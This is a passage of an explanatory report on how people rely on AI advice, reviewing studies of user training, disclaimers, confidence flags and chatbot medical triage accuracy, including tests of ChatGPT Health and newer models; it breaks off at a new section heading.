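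A more modest aim is to teach people which questions not to ask. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults without a university education. Both made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions, without affecting their willingness to ask lower-risk ones. This lesson is easy to apply, like the rule against using an app to decide whether to eat a wild mushroom. The trial measured intentions, though, and people may not stick to them when they are worried at night.

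### How long the lesson lasts

There is little evidence on how quickly the effects of training fade. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, people who had seen the aid fail early on said they trusted it about as much as before once it had made some 20 correct diagnoses. But they kept checking it carefully throughout the two-hour session, looking at 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% among people who hadn't seen a failure. People's reported trust may therefore be a poor measure of whether they have forgotten the lesson.

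Two hours and the two days between the French workshop and its test are both short gaps, and Clerc and colleagues call for longer studies. Some of the Volvo drivers had a longer gap between class and drive, but we can't tell from that experiment how much they had forgotten. Even the effects of real experience can fade, as they seem to have done for the young drivers who had been in severe collisions.

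Even if people remember their training perfectly, it can go out of date when the model changes. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers publish new descriptions with every update, but this works only if users read them.

### When training is worth the time

Training has to pay for the time it takes. Let T be the cost of the training, n the number of later decisions it helps with, p the chance of a wrong answer, L the loss from acting on one, and s the share of those losses that training prevents. Training is worth its cost when n × s × p × L is greater than T, or

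n > T / (s × p × L).

Suppose that 1% of an AI system's answers are wrong, that each wrong answer costs the user $1,000, and that $100 of training prevents half of these losses. Training then saves an average of $5 per decision, so the user recovers its cost after 20 decisions. That can make sense for a doctor or a plant operator, who may make many such decisions, but not for someone with a single question.

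When the stakes are much higher, training can pay for itself in a single decision, but checking is usually better. The forager in the first section could pay 50 for a pharmacist's opinion, which costs half as much as this training and is much more likely to catch a mistake. Training makes sense for a one-shot decision mainly when the stakes are high and no reliable check is available.

General chatbots can also fail in too many ways to stage each one in training. Suppose a chatbot answers questions on 50 subjects and can fail in three important ways on each. If every failure needs its own lesson, as the Berlin experiments suggest, users would need 150 lessons. In the 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, nine examples added about ten minutes. At that rate, 150 would take nearly three hours, and half the users might still draw the wrong conclusions.

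Few people would sit through that before asking whether a mushroom is edible. A published test score is quicker to read but hard to interpret. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what 85% accuracy on a standard benchmark would mean to an everyday user, and recommends simpler summaries of how a model is likely to perform. Even a clear summary would have to cover many subjects a given user will never ask about. Once the user asks a question, though, the chatbot's developer can show only the lesson that applies instead of all 150.

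## Can a warning at the moment of use do the job?

If a warning appears next to the answer, people don't have to remember their training. The simplest kind is the same disclaimer, that the AI may be wrong, with every answer. The alternative is a case-specific cue, such as the descriptions that Cabrera and colleagues attached to hotel reviews.

### How many answers carry a disclaimer

Language models' answers to medical questions now rarely include a disclaimer that the model isn't a doctor. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, drawn from common search-engine queries, to models from five companies in early 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from models released in 2022 and 0.97% of answers from models released in 2025.

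An answer counted only if it stated outright that the model was not a medical professional, with a phrase like "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Telling the user to see a doctor didn't count.

The trend is based on few models at either end. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and the 2025 figure is the average of four models, two of which never gave a disclaimer. In between, rates varied widely, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues also report a fall to 1.05% for questions about medical images. That figure doesn't fit their own results, because one of the four 2025 models gave a disclaimer with 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. That model alone would put the average at about 10%.

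Among newer models, the use of disclaimers seems to vary more by model than by year. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, for advice on 19 mental health cases. They wrote each case as if it came from a clinician, a relative or the patient. Of 35,055 answers, 11% carried a disclaimer and 85% recommended seeing a professional. Twenty-one of the models gave a disclaimer less than 2% of the time, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one 91% of the time. The researchers found no clear pattern across developers or generations.

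How often researchers find disclaimers evidently depends a great deal on which questions they ask and how they count. Both counts include GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues found a disclaimer in 80.7% of its mental health answers, while Flathers and colleagues found one in 4% to 24%, depending on who seemed to be asking. The difference between 1% and 11% therefore doesn't show that disclaimers recovered.

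*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) provides a third count, which covers referrals. In July 2025, Reis asked four models 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. The study rated each answer on a scale from no disclaimer to urgent advice to see a doctor, and recorded only the highest level the answer reached. It therefore did not count a disclaimer when the same answer also told the patient to see a doctor.

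| Count | Models | Questions | States that it is not a doctor | Refers the user to a professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Four released in 2025 | General medical | 0.97% | Not counted |
| Reis | Four, queried in July 2025 | General medical | Not counted separately | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues | 41, old and new | Mental health, from patients and relatives | 14% | 95% |

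A referral is more useful than a disclaimer because it tells people what to do. In the data from Reis, referrals also became more pressing as the questions became more urgent. Only 4 of 160 answers to the most urgent questions stopped short of plainly recommending a doctor, and 15 of 308 answers to the least urgent ones told the patient to go at once. (A language model made these ratings, and its agreement with doctors was moderate to good.)

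The urgency of a question is different from the chance that the answer is wrong. If nearly every answer includes a referral, people can't use it to tell which answers to doubt. Disclaimers may not help either. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

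All three counts used the developers' programming interfaces, so they leave out notices on a chatbot's own page, such as ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Someone using the website may see that line with every answer, even one without a disclaimer.

### Whether people act on a disclaimer

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested that warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three written cases with two possible diagnoses, chose one, and then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other. A randomly chosen group also saw the warning, displayed prominently. Students who saw it switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

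The title overstates the result. These students hardly followed ChatGPT in the first place, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise. If 15% switch without a warning, the data are compatible with anything from roughly 8% to 32% switching with one. And the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so switching wasn't a mistake. The trial could therefore show whether a warning makes people follow an AI less, but not whether it helps them reject bad advice. A disclaimer could reduce reliance more among people who rely heavily on an AI, as the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did even after reading a general warning.

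*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the wider research and distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. A disclaimer could make people sceptical without making them check, or make them check without finding the error, as happened with the Berlin students who looked at a reading and didn't take it in. All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine scepticism. So when a disclaimer has no effect, researchers usually can't tell at which step it failed.

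The review concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers. The trial with medical students is one of the main studies behind that conclusion, so the review doesn't independently confirm the trial's result. Another is an experiment by Bo and co-authors in which 400 people solved logic problems or estimated quantities in images with advice from a language model. A permanent disclaimer was one of three measures that reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task. But the measures generally didn't make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and some participants became more confident after poor decisions.

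Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a disclaimer makes people reject ten of every hundred answers at random. On average, they reject nine right answers and one wrong one. This reduces over-reliance but leaves them worse off unless they have something better to fall back on.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that a disclaimer can do harm by making an AI seem honest. In the study, 52 people each rated about ten short texts on finance, health or AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, while others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner. The disclaimer's placement made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them.

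That measure is questionable because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, while those who saw one gave averages of 3.23 to 3.40. The claim that disclaimers raise trust comes from written comments, including one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. The claim is worth testing, but there is little evidence for it so far.

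*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) asked 115 people how they would respond to 15 chatbot replies about symptoms. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The replies also differed in other ways, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers.

### When a general warning helps

The best evidence for general warnings comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants played clinicians deciding whether tissue samples showed an invented disease, with suggestions from a simulated AI. In the first experiment, 175 students heard that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. The two figures are equivalent, but emphasising errors did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions.

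In a second experiment, a general message about possible errors and biases also helped. In the third, the warning gave some protection, but people with the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

These participants could see the AI's mistakes for themselves, because they only had to judge whether a sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. People can do that well without assistance, so a warning only had to prompt them to look again. Someone with an unfamiliar mushroom can look as long as they like and still not know whether it is safe to eat. The participants also judged 60 samples with the AI, so the warning had many chances to take effect.

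A call for caution doesn't reliably help, even with images that people can judge for themselves. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports a benefit in only one of the four experiments behind the Peters and Scharlau finding described in the previous section.

A disclaimer seems most useful to people who can recognise an error once they look for it. It helps least when people ask because they don't know the answer, as most people with a one-shot question do.

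### What a flag tells the user

A case-specific cue can do better because it appears on some answers and not on others. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and its developer adds a cue that flags 80% of the wrong answers but also 10% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the cue sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Right | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
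| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |
| Share wrong | 14% | 0.45% | 2% |

The flag catches most errors, yet 86% of flagged answers are right, because there are so many more right answers to flag by mistake. In general, if p is the chance that an answer is wrong, d the share of wrong answers that get a flag and f the share of right answers that get one, the chance that a flagged answer is wrong is

d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p)).

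For an unflagged answer it is

(1 − d)·p / ((1 − d)·p + (1 − f)·(1 − p)).

A disclaimer on every answer has d = f = 1. The first formula then reduces to p, so the disclaimer doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong.

Whether a flag should change what people do depends on the rule from the first section, which is to check an answer when its chance of error is above c/L, the cost of checking divided by the loss from an undetected error. If a check costs $5 and an undetected error costs $100, the threshold is 5%. Without the flag, users do best to accept every answer, which costs them an average of $2 an answer. With it, they can check only the flagged answers. Checks then cost an average of 57 cents an answer and missed errors 40 cents, for a total of 97 cents, about half the cost without the flag.

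The flag affects whether the user should check the answer here because the threshold for checking lies between 0.45%, the chance that an unflagged answer is wrong, and 14%, the chance that a flagged one is. In the mushroom example the threshold was 0.1%, so the forager should check even an unflagged answer, and the missing flag would be dangerous if it reassured them. In the production-line game the threshold was 20%, so a player should accept even a flagged answer.

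### Why the flag has to explain itself

The user sees only a flag, not these percentages. They may take it to mean that the answer is probably wrong, or ignore it as legal boilerplate. A regular user could learn what it means by checking flagged answers, but this would be slow because only about one answer in nine gets a flag. Among users who check their first three flagged answers, 64% will find that all three were right (0.86³), and some of them will conclude that the flag is a nuisance.

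*Learning to Trust* (2026) describes the same difficulty with confidence scores that are systematically too high or too low. To correct for the bias, people have to combine many errors over repeated interactions and work out how often the AI is right at each level of stated confidence, which a person with only one question can't do.

The cue therefore has to state what it means and what to do next. For the traveller in the first section who asked about a cancellation fee, it could read: "About one in seven answers marked like this is wrong. Call the airline before you cancel." The experiment by Vicente and Matute gives some reason to state how many answers are wrong rather than how many are right. But they cite work by Kim and Song that found no difference between the two wordings, so the choice may not matter much.

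The number has to fit the kind of question. If the AI were wrong 20% of the time, two in three answers flagged by the same cue would be wrong, as would about 5% of the unflagged ones. If its error rate fell to 0.2%, fewer than 2% of flagged answers would be wrong. A better model can therefore make an unchanged flag much less informative, and a developer who never updates the text will overstate the risk.

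### Confidence scores in experiments

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested cues on 272 non-experts. Participants read a description of a Californian and judged whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and the others saw a prediction from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some of the participants who saw predictions also saw how confident the AI was in each one. Others saw how accurate the AI was for similar people, which the researchers obtained by training a second, simpler model on the first one's mistakes.

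People who worked alone were right 78.0% of the time, and those who saw only the AI's prediction were right 79.0% of the time. Those who were told beforehand that the AI was 80% accurate reached 79.6%. People shown confidence scores reached 82.5%, and those shown the AI's accuracy for similar people reached 81.5%. Only these last two groups did significantly better than people who worked alone. Their gains were small, but both groups slightly exceeded the 80% they would have got by copying the AI.

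The AI made eight errors in the 40 main cases. The researchers picked the cases so that the cue was low, and therefore helpful, for four of the errors and misleadingly high for the other four. The table compares people's odds of following the AI with those of people who saw only its prediction.

| AI's prediction | With confidence scores | With accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.1 times the odds | 2.2 times |
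| Wrong, with a low cue | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| Wrong, with a high cue | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |

The cues protected people from the errors they flagged but left them more vulnerable to the errors they missed. This is a drawback of case-specific cues that disclaimers don't share. People learn to expect a cue when something is wrong, so an error the AI makes confidently, without a cue, becomes more persuasive.

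Participants also found out after every decision whether they had been right, both in ten practice cases and throughout the main task. They could learn from this that the score was worth following, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a score they were seeing for the first time.

An earlier experiment on a similar task shows why a good cue may not lead to a better decision. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) told some of their 72 participants how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The participants trusted the AI more where it was more likely to be right, but their final decisions didn't become more accurate. The researchers suggest that a cue helps only if people have information that the AI lacks. When the AI was unsure, the participants often had no better information.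 A cue that sends the user to an airline or a pharmacist avoids this problem because someone else supplies the better answer.

In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice from an AI. The advice came with no information about the AI's uncertainty, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both amounts improved people's mental models of the AI and reduced mental strain. The larger amount didn't make the AI seem more transparent, and the researchers recommend the moderate one.

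The link to better decisions is indirect, however. In a statistical analysis, people with better mental models also relied on the AI more appropriately, but nobody can assign mental models at random. The comparison between moderate and large amounts is also rough, because each group had only about 34 people.

A low confidence score seems to slow people down. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that people trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer when its confidence was low.

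### Cues that look like checking

Long answers from a chatbot contain many claims, and one score for the whole answer doesn't show which are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing doubt. Its 192 participants saw eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model, and half the answers were wrong. One group saw a single bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning with an uncertainty figure for each step, and a third saw the model's uncertain words shaded red. The fourth group was shown no uncertainty. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

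None of the displays made people more accurate. People got 65.7% of the questions right without a display, and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one of the three displays. The shaded words made people agree with the model more often (73.0% against 67.4%), whether its answer was right or wrong. People who saw the diagram checked less. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without it, and did fewer web searches.

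One participant said there was no need to check because the tool had summarised all the key information. A detailed display can apparently make people feel that somebody else has already done the checking. The researchers suggest that the diagram may also have let people judge the answer well enough without outside sources, but the participants' accuracy doesn't support that.

The cues may have been poor. They came from GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, and the researchers chose not to select answers for which its uncertainty was accurate, because they wanted to reflect how such models behave in practice. Better cues might have helped, but users with one question can't tell a good cue from a bad one and would probably treat both the same way.

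Links to sources carry a similar risk. They make checking easier, which lowers c in the rule above, but they may only reassure people who don't open them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and other research in which citations raised trust when the cited material gave little support.

### Doubt expressed in words

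A chatbot can also say that it is unsure. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and co-authors in which people relied less on wrong answers when these began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective. *Is That Clear?* (2026) likewise cites evidence that expressing doubt in the first person can make people rely on an answer less.

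Tone alone may not be enough. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. The scenarios weren't a controlled test of tone, but the responses suggest that people easily overlook a "may" or "possibly" in the middle of a fluent paragraph.

Words like "I'm not sure" also don't show how large the risk is. They could describe an answer with a 5% or a 50% chance of being wrong, and the right response to each can be completely different. A number would fix this, but only if it is accurate. If nobody has measured how often answers with this wording are wrong, an honest warning can at least name the missing information, which the user can act on without knowing a probability. For example, the system could say, "I can't see the base of the stem, and that is what separates these two species."

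### Answering before the AI does

Some designs try to make people think by withholding the AI's answer until they have given their own. Researchers call this and similar measures cognitive forcing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that such measures may reduce over-reliance but require more effort, and *Is That Clear?* adds that people tend to like them less.

The flagging formula shows when it can help to have people answer before they see the AI's answer, because a disagreement between the two then works like a flag. Suppose there are two options, the person is right with probability u, and their errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is wrong, the person disagrees with it whenever they are right, so d = u. If the AI is right, they disagree whenever they are wrong, so f = 1 − u.

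If an AI is wrong 2% of the time and a person is right 90% of the time, the chance that the AI is wrong rises to 15.5% when they disagree, which is slightly better than the flag in the table. If the person is guessing (u = 0.5), it stays at 2%. People can't rely on feeling sure, either. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were right only 55% of the time when they were at least 90% confident. With that accuracy, a disagreement would raise the chance of an AI error to only 2.4%.

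People hold on to answers they feel sure of. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in an initial answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation from the AI. The analysis was exploratory and doesn't show that asking people for an answer first caused the resistance.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues and the trial by Kıyak and colleagues can't show this either, because everyone in them answered first. In Kıyak and colleagues' trial, about 15% of the medical students' answers changed, while roughly nine in ten of Jones and colleagues' participants who had received no feedback gave in on a question they felt unsure about. Committing to an answer evidently doesn't protect people who have little confidence in it.

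A better prompt for someone who gets only one try might ask for observations instead of a verdict. Before an app names a mushroom, it could ask whether the stem has a sac at its base. A novice can answer that, and the answer might expose a mistake. None of these experiments tested such a prompt.

### Whether an AI notices its own errors

Cues from the AI itself depend on its ability to detect that it may be wrong. If it is as confident in its errors as in its right answers, it will flag both equally often (d equals f), and the flag will be no more useful than a disclaimer, however clearly the developer explains it.

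Villavicencio and colleagues describe three common ways to estimate a language model's uncertainty. A developer can use the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, ask the model to state how sure it is, or have it answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The last method can find errors that a single answer wouldn't reveal. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2024 paper in which Farquhar and co-authors used a measure called semantic entropy to detect invented claims without an outside source. But repetition can't expose a mistake that a model makes every time. If an app always mistakes a particular death cap for an edible mushroom, ten identical answers will look like strong evidence that the mushroom is safe to eat.

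A separate model can also check for errors, but it may not find many. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model on the first model's mistakes. Their best version could tell right predictions from wrong ones with 66% accuracy on data balanced between the two, where guessing would have given about 50%, even though the task was simple and had a large set of known answers.

A model's answer may not convey useful information the model has about its own uncertainty. In experiments by Steyvers and co-authors, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, people's confidence in a language model's answers didn't match the model's accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, the gap shrank and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

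Villavicencio and colleagues cite research showing that language models often underestimate their own uncertainty when they answer wrongly. Quesma's mushroom trial is more hopeful. When the models could answer freely, they almost always added a warning if they mistook a poisonous species for an edible one, so d in the formula was close to 1. But if they add the same warning to nearly every edible mushroom, f is also close to 1, and the warning is a sensible general rule that doesn't single out the dangerous answers. To find out, a tester would have to count warnings on right answers as well as wrong ones.

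Even when an AI can't detect its own errors, someone else may know which types of case it gets wrong. A system only had to recognise the type of case, for instance, to attach the descriptions that Cabrera and colleagues used. A mushroom app that confuses two white species could attach a warning to every white mushroom it calls edible, even when it is confident. But no warning will appear for types of error that neither the AI nor its developer has found, and an answer without a warning may look safer than it is.

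## What happens when people ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital?

Someone who wakes at night with a bad headache may ask a chatbot whether it can wait until morning. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional. The paper also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, in which questions about users' own symptoms were more common in the evening and at night.

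Deciding whether to go to hospital meets all three conditions from the first section. Most people face the decision rarely, and with different symptoms each time. An error can be fatal. Feedback is poor, because someone who stays home and recovers never learns whether the advice was sound. The illness may have been dangerous and passed anyway. Someone who goes to hospital and is sent home with painkillers doesn't learn much either, since going may have been right given what anyone knew at the time.

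Chatbots now rarely say that they aren't doctors, but they almost always tell people to see one. People also need to know how soon to go. Doctors use the word triage for sorting cases by urgency. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent.

### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people with this decision. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each from five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person in each scenario should consider.

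The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK, who each read up to two scenarios as though the symptoms were their own. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Some had to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A randomly chosen control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. For most, this was a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

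| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Controls | 1.76 times the odds of people with a model | No significant difference from people with a model |

If a third of the chatbot users' answers named a relevant condition, then about 47% of the control group's answers did, given odds 1.76 times as high. Of all answers, 43% identified the right level of care, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

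### Where the information went missing

When given the full scenario, the models nearly always named a relevant condition. In conversations with people, they did so only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the loss in accuracy therefore happened before the model gave its advice.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the first message left out facts the model needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

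Two people given the brain-bleed scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The one difference between their messages was that only the second person said the headache had come on suddenly, though the researchers present this as an extreme case of inconsistency. The first person had read that detail in the scenario too but presumably didn't know it mattered, and GPT-4o could have asked about it.

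The second loss happened when people read the answers. A model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were relevant. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. One person explained their choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another held back a symptom to see whether the model's suggestions would fit it, which is a sensible way to test an advisor without feedback but gives the model less information to work with.

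A rough calculation shows how the two losses combine. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, and at most half of those ended with the person naming one:

0.69 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34.

If better questions raised the first figure to 95% and people read the answers as before, the result would be 0.95 × 0.50, or about 48%, roughly what the controls managed without a chatbot. If people took in every relevant condition that came up, it would be 69%. Better questions would therefore have fixed less than half of the problem. The calculation ignores conditions that people thought of themselves, so it slightly overstates how much they took from the answers.

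For the level of care, which matters more for safety, the models' own mistakes limited people's accuracy more than poor communication did. Even with all the facts, the models chose correctly 56% of the time, so perfect communication would have raised people's accuracy by only about 12 percentage points.

The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less coherently. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score better on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them would do better too.

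### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health rated too low

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The cases covered 30 scenarios, each written once with test results and vital signs and once without. The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, ran each case under 16 conditions, producing 960 answers. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a remark that could sway the judgement, such as a friend playing down the symptoms.

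Three doctors used clinical guidelines to set the right level of urgency for each case. For half of the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, where only one level was right.

| Right answer | Scenarios | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
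| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 48% | 52% | – |

The headline figure of 52% comes from 33 of 64 answers about only two scenarios, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The tool rated the urgency of an asthma attack too low in 28 of 32 answers. It did the same in five of 32 answers about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The researchers later added four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), and the tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. These results suggest that it does well when the danger is obvious and may fail when a patient is getting worse but still seems fairly well.

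Missing facts affected ChatGPT Health's answers too. When staying home was right, it was too cautious 95% of the time without test results and vital signs, and 34% of the time with them. Patients' remarks could also mislead it. In borderline cases, adding a remark that could sway the answer raised the share of answers that changed level of urgency from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care.

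### Recognising the danger and still advising a wait

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and a blood test showed slightly raised carbon dioxide. According to the researchers' published replies to their reviewers, ChatGPT Health described this as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing effectively. It then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the other scenario, it identified "early or mild" ketoacidosis and again advised waiting, although Ramaswamy and colleagues consider ketoacidosis an emergency by definition.

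These answers would have satisfied a user checking whether the chatbot understood the illness, because the diagnosis was right and the explanation mentioned the warning sign. But the recommendation didn't follow from them. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence of good advice, and a user has to know some medicine to notice the mismatch.

The chatbot's stated confidence wouldn't have helped either. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared answers to the same case. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) similarly reports that, in mental health cases, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they rated an emergency too low. A user who checked only the answers with less than high confidence would have caught none of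 those errors (d = 0 in the terms of the previous section).

### Alerts that came and went

ChatGPT Health was also meant to show an alert with the number of a suicide crisis line when a user was at high risk. The researchers tested this with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results, and got 224 answers.

In one scenario, the patient had thought of a specific method. The alert appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and history, and never when it also contained normal medical data such as laboratory values. The alert never appeared in two other scenarios with a specific method, but it appeared in 23 of 32 answers to a patient who hadn't thought of a method.

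The alert was unpredictable, as the researchers also say in their replies to reviewers. It appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) when the patient had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they didn't. The full results don't quite support the statement by Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk".

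An unpredictable alert is still a serious problem because its absence may reassure people in danger. But the count covers only the alert, and an answer without one could still have urged the person to get help.

### Objections to the test

Pulse, a British news site for doctors, reports that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The company added that it continuously updates the model. The journal's reviewers had raised several related objections.

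One reviewer doubted that the cases resembled real messages, which tend to be wordy and disorganised. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy cases probably made the test easier, so real users might fare worse. That is plausible, and the Oxford trial supports it, but their argument assumes that a real conversation would contain less information. A chatbot can ask questions, but the researchers' prompt told ChatGPT Health not to, and it had to pick one of four letters based on a single message.

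The same reviewer argued that people in a true emergency would phone for an ambulance instead of consulting a chatbot. The researchers answered that the tool is available around the clock and accepts urgent questions. Their results suggest another answer. People call an ambulance for an obvious stroke, and ChatGPT Health handled strokes correctly. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital is more likely to have symptoms that don't look like an emergency, and ChatGPT Health failed on those.

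Third, another reviewer pointed out that most of the 16 variations hardly affected the answers, so 960 answers are much weaker evidence than 960 different cases would be. Adding the four textbook emergencies to the original two reduces the share rated too low from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in daily life, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it.

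### The same cases on newer models

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the basic version of all 60 cases. It also reworded the cases as a patient might put them, without changing the facts, and let the models answer either with a letter or in their own words. The last column covers the two scenarios behind the original 52%.

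| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

ChatGPT Health had got 80.0% of the same basic versions right, so the newer models were barely better overall. Results on the emergencies depended heavily on the form of the answer.

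Every free-text answer scored as not urgent enough told the patient to see a doctor soon, and most added conditions. When the ketoacidosis case came without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two language models scored the answers by their main recommendation, so they put such answers in the "24–48 hours" category. A doctor reviewed 23 of the free-text answers and considered 20 safe. This doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once, so part of the original failure may be a disagreement between doctors.

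Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the format may have changed the models' advice, as well as the score the same advice received. Conditional advice also works only if the patient reads all of it and can carry it out. For example, someone without a glucose meter has to notice the part that covers them.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant as substantially better at recognising urgent cases, asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty. But tests from July and August suggest that models still often gave advice before they had the facts.

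### Advice before questions

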